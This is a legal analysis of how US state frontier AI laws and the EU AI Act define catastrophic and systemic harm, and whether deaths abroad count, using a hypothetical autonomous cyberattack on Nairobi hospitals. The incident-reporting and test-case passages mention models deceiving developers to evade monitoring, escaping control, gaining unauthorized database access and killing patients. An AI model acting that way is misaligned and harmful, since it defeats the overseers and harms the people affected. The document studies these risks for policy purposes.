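# Whose harms count in frontier AI laws: how statutes define catastrophic and systemic risk

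## What does a definition of catastrophic harm do in a frontier AI law?

A frontier AI law places special duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first one in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter on the same class of models. Each law has a clause, the harm definition, that sets how severe a harm must be, and of what kind, before the special duties apply. Some definitions give a number of casualties or an amount of damage, while others describe effects on society. A definition can also limit where the harm must occur or who must suffer it, and a California or EU law with such a limit may exclude disasters abroad.

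### The models, the companies and the laws

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, citing its link with benchmark scores. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting later rounds of training. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of that.

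In the state laws, anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and the heavier duties apply only to these developers. Companies that only use somebody else's model, or build products on it, are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

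California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It is a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White of the law firm Wiley Rein. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, though some of its main duties don't apply until 2028. Its notable addition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Because developers release their models nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier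 AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

South Korea, Japan and China have their own AI laws or rules, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills. Some governments have also given a public body an evaluation mandate, which is an instruction to test AI models for stated dangers.

### What hangs on the definition

The three state laws require a company to look for certain dangers, publish how it handles them and tell the state when something goes wrong. They do not ban the release of a model for being dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, describes the aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The definition of catastrophic harm determines which risks that evidence covers.

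Take California, whose enacted text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Suppose that the safety team at a large frontier developer finds a new model to be very good at breaking into computer networks. The legal weight of the finding depends on whether that skill could pose a "catastrophic risk" as the Act defines the term. If it could, several things follow:

- The company's frontier AI framework, a published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, has to deal with it.
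- When the company releases the model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results.
- If the company assesses the same risk from using the model internally, a summary goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
- The company may not make false or misleading statements about the risk.
- Employees whose job is to manage such risks may take a warning to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public.

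If the skill falls outside the definition, it sets off none of these duties.

Incident reporting depends less on the definition. The state laws require frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to a state office. Two are tied to catastrophic risk: harm that results when such a risk comes true, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows the risk has materially grown. The other two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output) and loss of control over the model, and these count if they lead to even one death or bodily injury. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three laws also require them to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

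The laws penalize companies for failing to do these things, and a catastrophe alone does not trigger a penalty. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, misstates a risk, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The engrossed version of Illinois's bill, which preceded the enacted law, had the same maximums. Whistleblower protection is less uniform. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped it from the final law.

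The EU's counterpart to catastrophic risk is systemic risk, and its definition can have greater consequences. Article 55 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission also lists the power to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission prefers to begin with technical talks, but a dispute about systemic risk could decide whether a model stays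 on the European market.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Does this law apply abroad?" can mean at least three things.

- Whom does the law bind? The scope clause settles this, by naming the developers or models that the law covers.
- Whose harm does it count? This is the job of the harm definition.
- Who may enforce the law, or learn of an incident? The answer lies in the clauses on penalties, reports and confidentiality.

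New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, but its definition of harm refers to "more than fifty people" without specifying where they must be. The state also handles enforcement, with incident reports going to an office in its Department of Financial Services and its Attorney General bringing the lawsuits. Victims have no right to sue under the Act, wherever they live.

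A scope clause can be confused with a definition of whose harms count. Article 2 of the AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text, covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether" they are in the Union or in a third country. It also lists "affected persons that are located in the Union", but being covered by the Regulation does not by itself determine whose injuries can make a risk systemic.

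Foreign governments might not receive reports of incidents that harm people in their countries. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but AGORA's copy of the Act does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

### The parts of a harm definition

The three state laws share an almost identically worded definition, which is a useful example because its parts are easy to separate.

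- A casualty threshold. The figure is death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. Injuries alone are enough, so the Brookings paraphrase, "more than fifty deaths", is too narrow.
- A damage threshold. More than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it, also suffices. A fall in a company's share price does not count. Whichever threshold applies, the harm must come from a single incident, so ten separate attacks with ten deaths each do not add up to a catastrophe.
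- A list of causes. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A disaster with some other cause falls outside, however large it is.
- A causal test. The developer's activity with the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which is less than being its only cause. The risk must also be foreseeable.
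- Exclusions. One covers information that was already publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. Another covers lawful activity of the federal government.
- A territorial limit, if there is one. This is wording that counts harm only if it falls on the territory, market, residents or citizens of the jurisdiction that made the law.

The wording of a territorial limit affects whose harms count. An American law that counted only deaths on US territory would include a Kenyan student who dies in Los Angeles but exclude a US citizen who dies in Nairobi. A law that counted only the deaths of US citizens would do the reverse.

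Not every definition has all these parts. The EU's describes kinds of effect and ties them to the Union market, but it has no casualty figure or sum of money.

### Express limits, implied limits and silence

Lawmakers can state a territorial limit in a definition, imply one, or not mention place. Article 3 of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, has examples of all three in definitions other than that of systemic risk.

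An express limit names the place or the people that the harm must affect. The EU AI Act's definition of a "widespread infringement" includes harm to the collective interests of "individuals residing in at least two Member States". A Californian company that sells in the EU has to obey the Act, but under that wording only harm to EU residents counts. This combination of foreign companies and domestic victims is the reverse of New York's.

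An implied limit does not mention location, but it sets a test that foreign harm will rarely pass. Under the Act, a "serious incident" can be a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A person in Nairobi may suffer the same injury as a person in Lisbon, but the injury qualifies under this test only if EU law imposed the obligation that was breached. Borderline cases are open to dispute, because a duty under EU law may sometimes apply to a company's conduct abroad.

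The same definition of a serious incident also includes "the death of a person", which leaves open who the person is and where the death happens. Read literally, it covers any death anywhere. The opposing argument is that legislators normally write for their own territory and public, and would have said so if they meant to cover the whole world. The words alone cannot settle this, so the answer also depends on the rest of the statute and the rules courts use for laws that do not mention place.

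### The hospital test case

A regulator that counts only domestic harm has less reason to prevent harm that falls mostly abroad, and the developers it supervises have less reason to look for it. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm "within their borders". A country with no frontier developer of its own will depend heavily on what another country's law requires developers to look for and disclose.

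A hypothetical case helps to compare the laws. A frontier model made in California, acting without human oversight, carries out a cyberattack on hospitals in Nairobi. Sixty patients die, and nobody in the United States or the EU is hurt.

This example is designed so that only the location of the deaths is in doubt. The sixty deaths exceed the threshold of 50, and they result from a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the state laws' list of causes, and the model clearly contributed to the attack. The developer in the example is also a large frontier developer that offers the model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, so no scope clause excludes it. This kind of conduct is plausible, since models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, as Ziosi and colleagues note. The question under each law is whether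 the sixty deaths in Nairobi count.

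## Do deaths outside the state count under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

The sixty deaths in Nairobi count under the wording of all three laws. The victims don't have to live in the state, die there or hold any particular citizenship, and the damaged property can be anywhere. A court could still read a geographic limit into the definitions, but the support for one is fairly weak, consisting of some legislative findings and an open question about criminal law.

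### The wording, clause by clause

All three states now use the definition of catastrophic risk from *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York adopted it in *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which repealed and replaced the first version of the RAISE Act. Illinois followed with SB 315, which builds on the other two laws, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine found that Illinois closely tracked the earlier definitions and thresholds. The definition in the enacted Illinois law, Public Act 104-0538, differs from California's only in how it writes the numbers and joins the items of the list.

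The casualty threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". None of the laws defines "people". New York and Illinois define "person", but that definition mainly matters for who can be a developer, and it has no residence requirement either. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold.

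Victims in different countries also count toward the same total. Suppose the attack on the Nairobi hospitals spread to a hospital in Oakland and killed 30 people in Kenya and 25 in California. The total of 55 passes the threshold. If only deaths in California counted, the total would be 25 and the attack would not legally be a catastrophe. A territorial limit can therefore exclude local victims from the law's definition as well as foreign ones.

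For the $1 billion threshold, all three laws define property as "tangible or intangible property" and don't restrict where it is located. The exclusion of lost equity value likewise applies wherever the shares trade. The casualty and property thresholds don't combine, so an attack that seriously injured 45 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would meet neither. The laws also don't specify how to value foreign property or which exchange rate to use, which a developer would need to know for a loss close to $1 billion.

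The laws also don't define "single incident," which could matter a good deal for attacks that cross borders. If a model attacks hospitals in one country after another over three weeks, its developer could describe the result as several incidents with 30 or 40 deaths each. The wording doesn't make a border the dividing line, but attacks in separate countries are easier to present as separate incidents.

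None of the listed causes depends on location. Expert-level help with a weapon counts wherever somebody builds or releases the weapon. A model can evade its developer's control from any server. The laws do not define "cyberattack", and the term covers any target. The only exclusion that refers to a government is for lawful activity of the US federal government.

### Place in the scope clauses

Two of the laws contain geographic terms outside their definitions of harm. New York's scope clause limits the whole article to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". This condition applies to the model, so once a company offers a model in New York, its duties cover that model's catastrophic risks, and deaths count equally wherever they occur.

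The clause can also exclude harm inside New York. A company that trained a model in California and used it only in its offices there would have no duties under the RAISE Act. This would be true even if the model hacked into hospital computers in Manhattan, unless a court treated the attack itself as "operating" in New York.

Illinois has no general clause of this kind, but it ties one duty to the state. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer that builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly "in this State" must pay a fee and file a statement listing its name, addresses, main owners and contacts. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day. The duties to publish a framework, report incidents and hire an auditor have no such condition.

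California's SB 53 has no clause limiting it to models developed, sold or used in California. Read literally, it binds a laboratory in Shanghai that has never had a Californian customer, though the US Constitution limits how far a state's laws can reach.

The wording of the New York and Illinois laws strengthens the case for counting deaths outside the state. The drafters wrote "in New York state" or "in this State" where they wanted a link to the state, but left those words out of the definition of harm. Lawyers often treat such a contrast as a sign of intent. Here it is moderate evidence, because both legislatures copied the definition from California and may never have thought about where the victims would be. California's SB 53 contains no such contrast, so the best comparison is with the bill that came before it.

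### Signs of a local purpose

California's legislature opened SB 53 with findings about AI, including that it could bring a "wide range of benefits for Californians and the California economy". New York's legislature used the same sentence, including the reference to wildfire forecasting, but changed the beneficiaries to "New Yorkers and the New York economy". These statements about AI's benefits are the most local language in either law. The findings on danger don't mention any state. California's refer to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and New York's refer to catastrophic risks in general.

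The sentence about benefits is also older than the definition, since it appears almost word for word in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047. It seems to have been carried over from that bill, which would make it weak evidence of whom the 2025 drafters wanted to protect. Illinois enacted the same definition without any findings.

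A better argument for a limit rests on the word "public". Both sets of findings present incident reports as a way to learn of threats "to the public", and a state legislature's public is normally its own residents. But even a legislature that cared only about its residents would have good reason to count deaths abroad, because a model that can shut down hospitals in Nairobi can probably do the same in Fresno. According to California's findings, incident reports are meant to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and deaths in Nairobi would be evidence of such a risk. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

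The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, contains a small sign of a wider purpose. In it, the bill's author, Senator Wiener, quotes a state working group's warning of "far-reaching consequences for the state and beyond". "Beyond" could mean other US states or other countries, so the phrase is only weak evidence of how far that purpose extends.

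The word "public" could matter to whistleblowers. In California and Illinois, an employee who warns of a catastrophic risk is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it seriously endangers "the public health or safety". If the danger lay entirely in Kenya, the company could argue that "public" means the people of the state and that the employee had no protection. If the company had also broken the law, the employee could still rely on the separate protection for disclosing a violation. California put a second copy of the definition in its Labor Code for its whistleblower protections. This copy applies to all foundation models, including those below the computing threshold, and has the same two figures and no geographic wording.

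As well as cyberattacks, the three laws cover unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a human done it, but none specifies whose criminal law applies. A court could use its own state's definition of murder regardless of where the conduct happened. It could instead apply the state's criminal law together with that law's territorial limits, in which case a killing in Kenya might not be a crime. Or it could apply Kenyan law.

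The first reading seems the most natural. The clause already requires imagining a human in the model's place, and its purpose is to sort kinds of conduct, which has little to do with whether a Californian prosecutor could bring the case. Still, the second reading would add a territorial limit that the rest of the definition lacks. Suppose a model running a telehealth service in Nairobi without supervision deliberately prescribed lethal doses to sixty patients. This involves no cyberattack, so unless the model had also evaded control, the deaths would count only if the conduct amounted to murder.

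The hospital test case doesn't raise this difficulty, because the clause lists "cyberattack" separately from the four crimes. The case meets every other condition, so under all three laws the attack is a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the developer must report it as a critical safety incident. Only California's law is currently in force.

### How the wording arose

SB 1047 did contain a territorial limit, in one part of its definition. Its term was "critical harm", and a developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling it. A harm could qualify by any of four routes:

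- **Weapons:** mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Infrastructure:** mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions.
- **Crime:** the same casualties or damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime under the Penal Code.
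- **Other grave harms:** harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill counted an asset as critical infrastructure if its loss would cripple security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". The asset itself could be elsewhere, so a power line in Nevada that supplied Los Angeles would have qualified, but hospitals in Nairobi would not.

The hospital test case would thus have failed on the infrastructure route. It might have succeeded on the crime route, which didn't limit where the harm occurred, if sixty deaths counted as "mass casualties", a term for which the bill set no number. The geographic limit would matter more if a human hacker got precise instructions from the model and carried out the attack himself. The crime route would then be closed, because a human was in charge. The infrastructure route would cover hospitals in Los Angeles but not in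 Nairobi, so the Nairobi attack could count only under the vague category of other grave harms.

SB 53 dropped the concept of critical infrastructure, and with it the words "in the state." This is weak evidence that California's legislature gave up the in-state limit deliberately, since the drafters may only have wanted a simpler list of dangers. Under the enacted text, the human hacker's attack falls outside the definition in both cities, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

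The July 8, 2025 draft set a different casualty threshold, more than 100 people. The damage threshold was already $1 billion, for "damage to rights in money or property". The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it much harder to split a campaign across several countries into separate incidents. The draft also covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack.

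By September 5, amendments had halved the casualty threshold to 50 people and removed the reference to a scheme or course of conduct. A second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including tighter definitions and the new exclusion for lost equity. It omits the lower casualty threshold, which broadened the bill.

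As introduced in 2025, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. Exactly 100 deaths would have met that threshold but not the one in California's July draft, which required more than 100. The New York bill did not specify where the victims had to be and had no scope clause. Both it and SB 1047 referred to crimes in their own state's penal code, which made clear which jurisdiction's criminal law applied. The enacted laws leave that question open. When New York rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, it adopted California's definition, which lowered the figure to 50.

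The findings in California and New York give no reason for either number, and Illinois has no findings. One possible explanation, that a high threshold suits a law that can stop a release, fits New York but not California. New York's original bill could have stopped a release, and the threshold fell when the duties became lighter. But California, where the figure of 50 came from, had a July draft that combined a threshold of 100 people with disclosure duties alone. The three states' use of the same figure adds little support for the explanation, since New York and Illinois took it from California.

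The change was decisive for the hospital test case, because sixty deaths would have been too few under California's July draft or New York's original bill, wherever they occurred.

### Louisiana's infrastructure bill

The engrossed version of the Louisiana Legislature's *Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act* (2026), or SB 474, has the same thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, and also doesn't specify where the harm must occur. But its list of causes limits which cyberattacks count. They must be attacks on critical infrastructure, which the bill defines as systems, assets and networks "so vital to the state or the United States" that their loss would be debilitating.

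This test is wider than SB 1047's, since importance to any part of the country is enough. It also covers infrastructure the country depends on, wherever it is located. A chip factory in Taiwan could qualify if its loss would cripple the American economy, and the deaths of Taiwanese workers would then count. Hospitals in Nairobi would be very unlikely to qualify. The bill lists "healthcare delivery systems" as an example of critical infrastructure, but the examples presumably have to meet the general test too.

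As in SB 1047, there is a way around the limit. Another listed cause is unsupervised conduct that would be a felony under state or federal law, and the examples include unauthorized access to computer systems. An unsupervised break-in at a Nairobi hospital would seem to qualify, although a court would have to decide whether it counts if American law could not punish it because the computers are in Kenya. The incident report would also have to indicate whether there was a risk to energy, health care or port infrastructure "in the state or in any other jurisdiction", so the drafters evidently expected some reportable incidents to affect places outside the state.

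Louisiana had apparently not enacted the bill by July 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive law of this kind, after California and New York.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Words of place in the harm definition | Hospital test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Critical infrastructure judged by effects "in the state" | Uncertain; possible on the crime route |
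| New York A. 6453 (as introduced, 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | None | Does not count: too few deaths |
| California SB 53 (draft of July 2025) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | None | Does not count: too few deaths |
| California SB 53 (enacted 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None | Counts |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended, 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None | Counts |
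| Illinois SB 315 (enacted 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None | Counts |
| Louisiana SB 474 (engrossed 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Critical infrastructure "vital to the state or the United States" | Probably counts, as a felony |

### A billion dollars is a harder test where property is cheap

Fifty-one deaths meet the casualty threshold whether they occur in Nairobi or Los Angeles. But the damage threshold is harder to reach in some places, even though the definition doesn't mention location, because the same physical destruction costs less where buildings, equipment and savings are worth less.

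Suppose an unsupervised model commits theft, one of the listed crimes, by emptying people's savings accounts. In a country where the victims' savings average $12,000, the loss passes the $1 billion threshold only if there are more than about 83,000 victims. In a poorer country where they average $800, it takes more than 1.25 million. A theft that ruined a million people in the poorer country would therefore not be catastrophic under any of the three laws, although one that ruined 100,000 people in the richer country would be.

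The same bias exists between rich and poor counties in the United States, but the differences between countries are much larger. A disaster in a poor country will usually qualify only if it causes enough casualties. Excluding lost equity value offsets the bias slightly, because these losses are greatest in countries with large stock markets.

SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold every year in line with California's consumer prices. The enacted laws fix the sum at $1 billion, so inflation will gradually make it easier to reach. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money.

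California has no regular process for revisiting the figure. Each year, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it has no such duty for catastrophic risk. The offices in charge in New York and Illinois can recommend any change to the law in their annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029, including a different damage threshold or a sentence on where the victims must be. New York's office can also adopt rules to implement the Act, so it could state its own view of whether deaths abroad count before a court has to decide.

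## Can a US state legislate against harm outside its borders?

A state probably can, if the companies it regulates have a real connection to the state. The limits on a state's reach mostly concern the conduct it regulates, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly regulate what developers publish and report. Deaths abroad matter only as a measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer could still ask a state court to read the laws narrowly, or argue that the US Constitution forbids them.

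### What state courts presume

Courts in all three states presume that a statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. Lawyers call this the presumption against extraterritoriality.

The leading California case on this question is *Diamond Multimedia Systems v. Superior Court* (1999). Investors accused a San Jose company of inflating its share price with false statements. Many had bought their shares in other states, and the company argued that California's securities law did not cover those purchases. The California Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the presumption against extraterritoriality concerns conduct outside the state. The alleged deception took place in California, even though people elsewhere bore the losses.

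New York's highest court dealt with the reverse situation in *Global Reinsurance Corp. v. Equitas* (2012). The New York branch of a German reinsurer alleged a conspiracy in the London insurance market. The branch suffered its loss in New York, but the court refused to apply the state's antitrust statute to conduct in London.

Both decisions depended on where the conduct took place, which favors counting deaths abroad. Suppose the developer in the hospital test case never reports the attack. California's Attorney General would sue over the company's failure to report to a California office. The sixty deaths in Nairobi would only show that the company had a duty to report, and the state would not be applying California law to conduct in Kenya.

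The Illinois case is less helpful to the state. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), policyholders from 48 states sued an Illinois-based insurer over cheap replacement parts in car repairs, arguing that the scheme came from its headquarters. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer fraud law covers a transaction only if its circumstances occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, and excluded repairs done elsewhere. A San Francisco developer that failed to report to Illinois could argue that almost everything relevant happened in California and Kenya. Illinois could reply that *Avery* was about customers' claims for money, while the duty to report is owed to the state itself.

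A developer's best argument for counting only local deaths may come from *Small v. United States* (2005), a federal gun case. Federal law barred people convicted of a serious crime "in any court" from having a gun, and Gary Small had bought one in Pennsylvania after a conviction in Japan. As with the AI laws, the regulated conduct was local, and only the event that brought it under the law was foreign. The US Supreme Court nevertheless read "any court" to mean any American court, because it assumed that Congress usually has domestic matters in mind. A developer could ask a state court to limit "more than 50 people" in the same way.

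But the Court's reasons in *Small* were specific to convictions. Some foreign courts punish conduct that is legal in the United States, and some do not hold fair trials, so a foreign conviction is a less reliable sign than a domestic one that someone is dangerous. Deaths in a Kenyan hospital are about as good a sign that a model is dangerous as deaths in an American hospital. State courts also don't have to follow *Small* when they interpret state statutes.

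The presumption is more likely to affect which developers a law binds, especially in California, whose law requires no link to the state. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, appellate lawyer Allon Kedem suggests that courts might read such a law as covering only products sold or used in the state, partly to avoid a constitutional problem. That reading would exempt foreign laboratories with no Californian customers, but it would not change whose deaths count for the developers still covered.

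### The limit on regulating other states' commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer that states may not obstruct this commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) divides the doctrine into principles against discrimination, extraterritoriality and excessive burdens.

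Discrimination is the easiest objection to rule out, because the three laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and California's falls heavily on companies based in the state.

The broadest statement of the extraterritoriality principle, which limits a state's power to control conduct outside its borders, comes from *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut had required out-of-state brewers to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states, which in effect restricted what they could charge in those states. The Supreme Court struck the law down and told judges to ask whether the "practical effect" of a law is to control conduct beyond the state's boundaries, and to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

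Read literally, *Healy* would threaten all three AI laws. A developer normally has one safety framework for a model it offers nationwide, so a rule about that framework has practical effects everywhere. But according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the modern test comes from two alcohol-price cases from the 1980s, and the Court has not applied it in recent decades.

The Supreme Court sharply narrowed the principle in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small stalls. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the cost of changing the stalls fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued for what the Court called an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. The justices unanimously rejected that rule. They read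 *Healy* as a case about price laws that favored local buyers or sellers, and pointed out that many ordinary state laws influence behavior elsewhere.

Paul Mezzina, another appellate lawyer in the a16z interview, thinks the decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* left open what happens when a state directly regulates conduct elsewhere. California may ban its own shops from selling pork from pigs raised in a certain way, but a law that made it illegal to raise pigs that way in Iowa whenever the meat later reached California would be much more vulnerable to challenge. Denning (2023) has "Extraterritoriality Is Dead" in its subtitle, which may slightly overstate the decision's effect.

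Other parts of the Constitution might forbid such a law. William Jay, the third lawyer on the panel, points to the Due Process Clause, which prevents a state from punishing conduct with which it has no valid connection. His example is Idaho fining someone who has never been there for traveling from Virginia to England to drink a pint and eat cheese.

Most duties under the AI laws look more like the rule about Californian shops, at least for companies that offer their models in the state. California's requirement that companies summarize risks from internal use is closer to the Iowa example, because the Act does not specify where that use must take place. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only there, California would be demanding information about activity entirely in Texas. A court could avoid the problem by requiring some connection to California.

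These tests do not depend on where the victims are. If California counted only deaths in California, its demand for information from the Texas laboratory would be just as open to challenge.

### Do deaths elsewhere count as a local benefit?

A law that passes the first two tests still faces the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state. The grower was already packing them at a plant 31 miles away in California and would have needed to spend about $200,000 on a new one. Arizona wanted buyers to know that the high-quality melons were grown there. The Supreme Court found this interest too slight to justify the cost.

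Under *Pike*, a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative [claimed] local benefits", as quoted in *Dormant Commerce Clause*, an article on state antitrust legislation. The word "local" matters for the AI laws because deaths prevented in Nairobi, or in Texas, may count for little or nothing when a court weighs the benefits of a California law.

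In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court considered an Illinois law that let state officials hold up corporate takeovers, including offers to shareholders who lived elsewhere. The Court held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders, so their protection could not help justify the law. A challenger to a state AI law could likewise argue that the state has no legitimate interest in protecting patients in Kenya.

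California would have a good argument that it doesn't need the Kenyan patients to justify the law, because evidence that a model can attack hospitals abroad also helps to protect Californians. Counting foreign deaths adds little to the developer's burden, because it tests the model's hacking skills once, wherever the victims might be. A territorial limit could make compliance harder, since the developer would have to estimate how many of the possible victims lived in California.

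The extra burden is clearest after an attack like the one in the hospital test case, when all the harm is abroad but the developer must still report it. But filing one report is a small burden, and it would warn the state about a model that its own residents use.

A challenger might have more success disputing that the law has local benefits at all. Mezzina says courts look for laws that impose severe burdens for speculative benefits, such as Iowa's ban on 65-foot trailers. Iowa claimed the ban made its roads safer, but it allowed 55-foot trailers, and the Court saw no evidence that the longer ones were more dangerous. An AI developer could similarly argue that a catastrophe with more than 50 victims is speculative. But the AI laws mostly require documents, which is a lighter burden than the disruption Iowa's ban caused to freight across the Midwest.

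How judges should apply *Pike* is unsettled. In the pork case, three justices thought courts could not meaningfully weigh a moral interest in animal welfare against economic costs. Four justices, including two of those three, found the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The other five thought the producers had plausibly alleged one. Mezzina notes that lower courts may have to follow the view of the four, even though a majority of the Court disagreed.

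The pork case also makes *MITE* look less decisive. California's law survived even though most of the animals it was meant to protect lived in other states. But the justices disagreed about whether voters' moral concern for animals elsewhere counts as a local benefit, so the case does not establish that concern for people abroad would count as one.

### States and foreign affairs

Counting deaths abroad might seem to draw a state into foreign policy, which belongs to the federal government. The leading modern case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), involved a disclosure law. California required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law aimed to help Holocaust survivors and their families claim unpaid insurance. Insurers that did not comply could lose their licenses.

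The federal government had instead made agreements with Germany, Austria and France, and was encouraging European insurers to settle claims voluntarily through an international commission. The Supreme Court struck down California's law by 5 to 4 because it interfered with this policy. So a state cannot defend an AI law just by pointing out that it only requires disclosure.

The three AI laws still differ greatly from the law at issue in *Garamendi*. None of them singles out a country, is meant to settle a dispute with one, or requires a developer to contact a foreign government.

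A state's reporting law could conflict with a future agreement between the United States and other countries on how to handle AI incidents. For example, the agreement might require developers to report attacks on foreign hospitals only to a federal agency, so that diplomats could control what was disclosed. A state law that required a separate report within 72 hours might then conflict with the agreement. The conflict would come from the reporting duty, so a court could set that duty aside for such incidents without changing the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

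Without an agreement of this kind, a president's general wish for lighter AI regulation would probably not be enough. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not by itself override Texas's procedural rules to carry out an international court's judgment. The Court said its earlier cases on settling claims, including *Garamendi*, covered a narrow set of circumstances.

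### The argument about consent

Opponents of state frontier laws also object on broader democratic grounds. They argue that a developer cannot easily build one model for California and another for Ohio, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people who cannot vote in its elections. President Trump objected in his December 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

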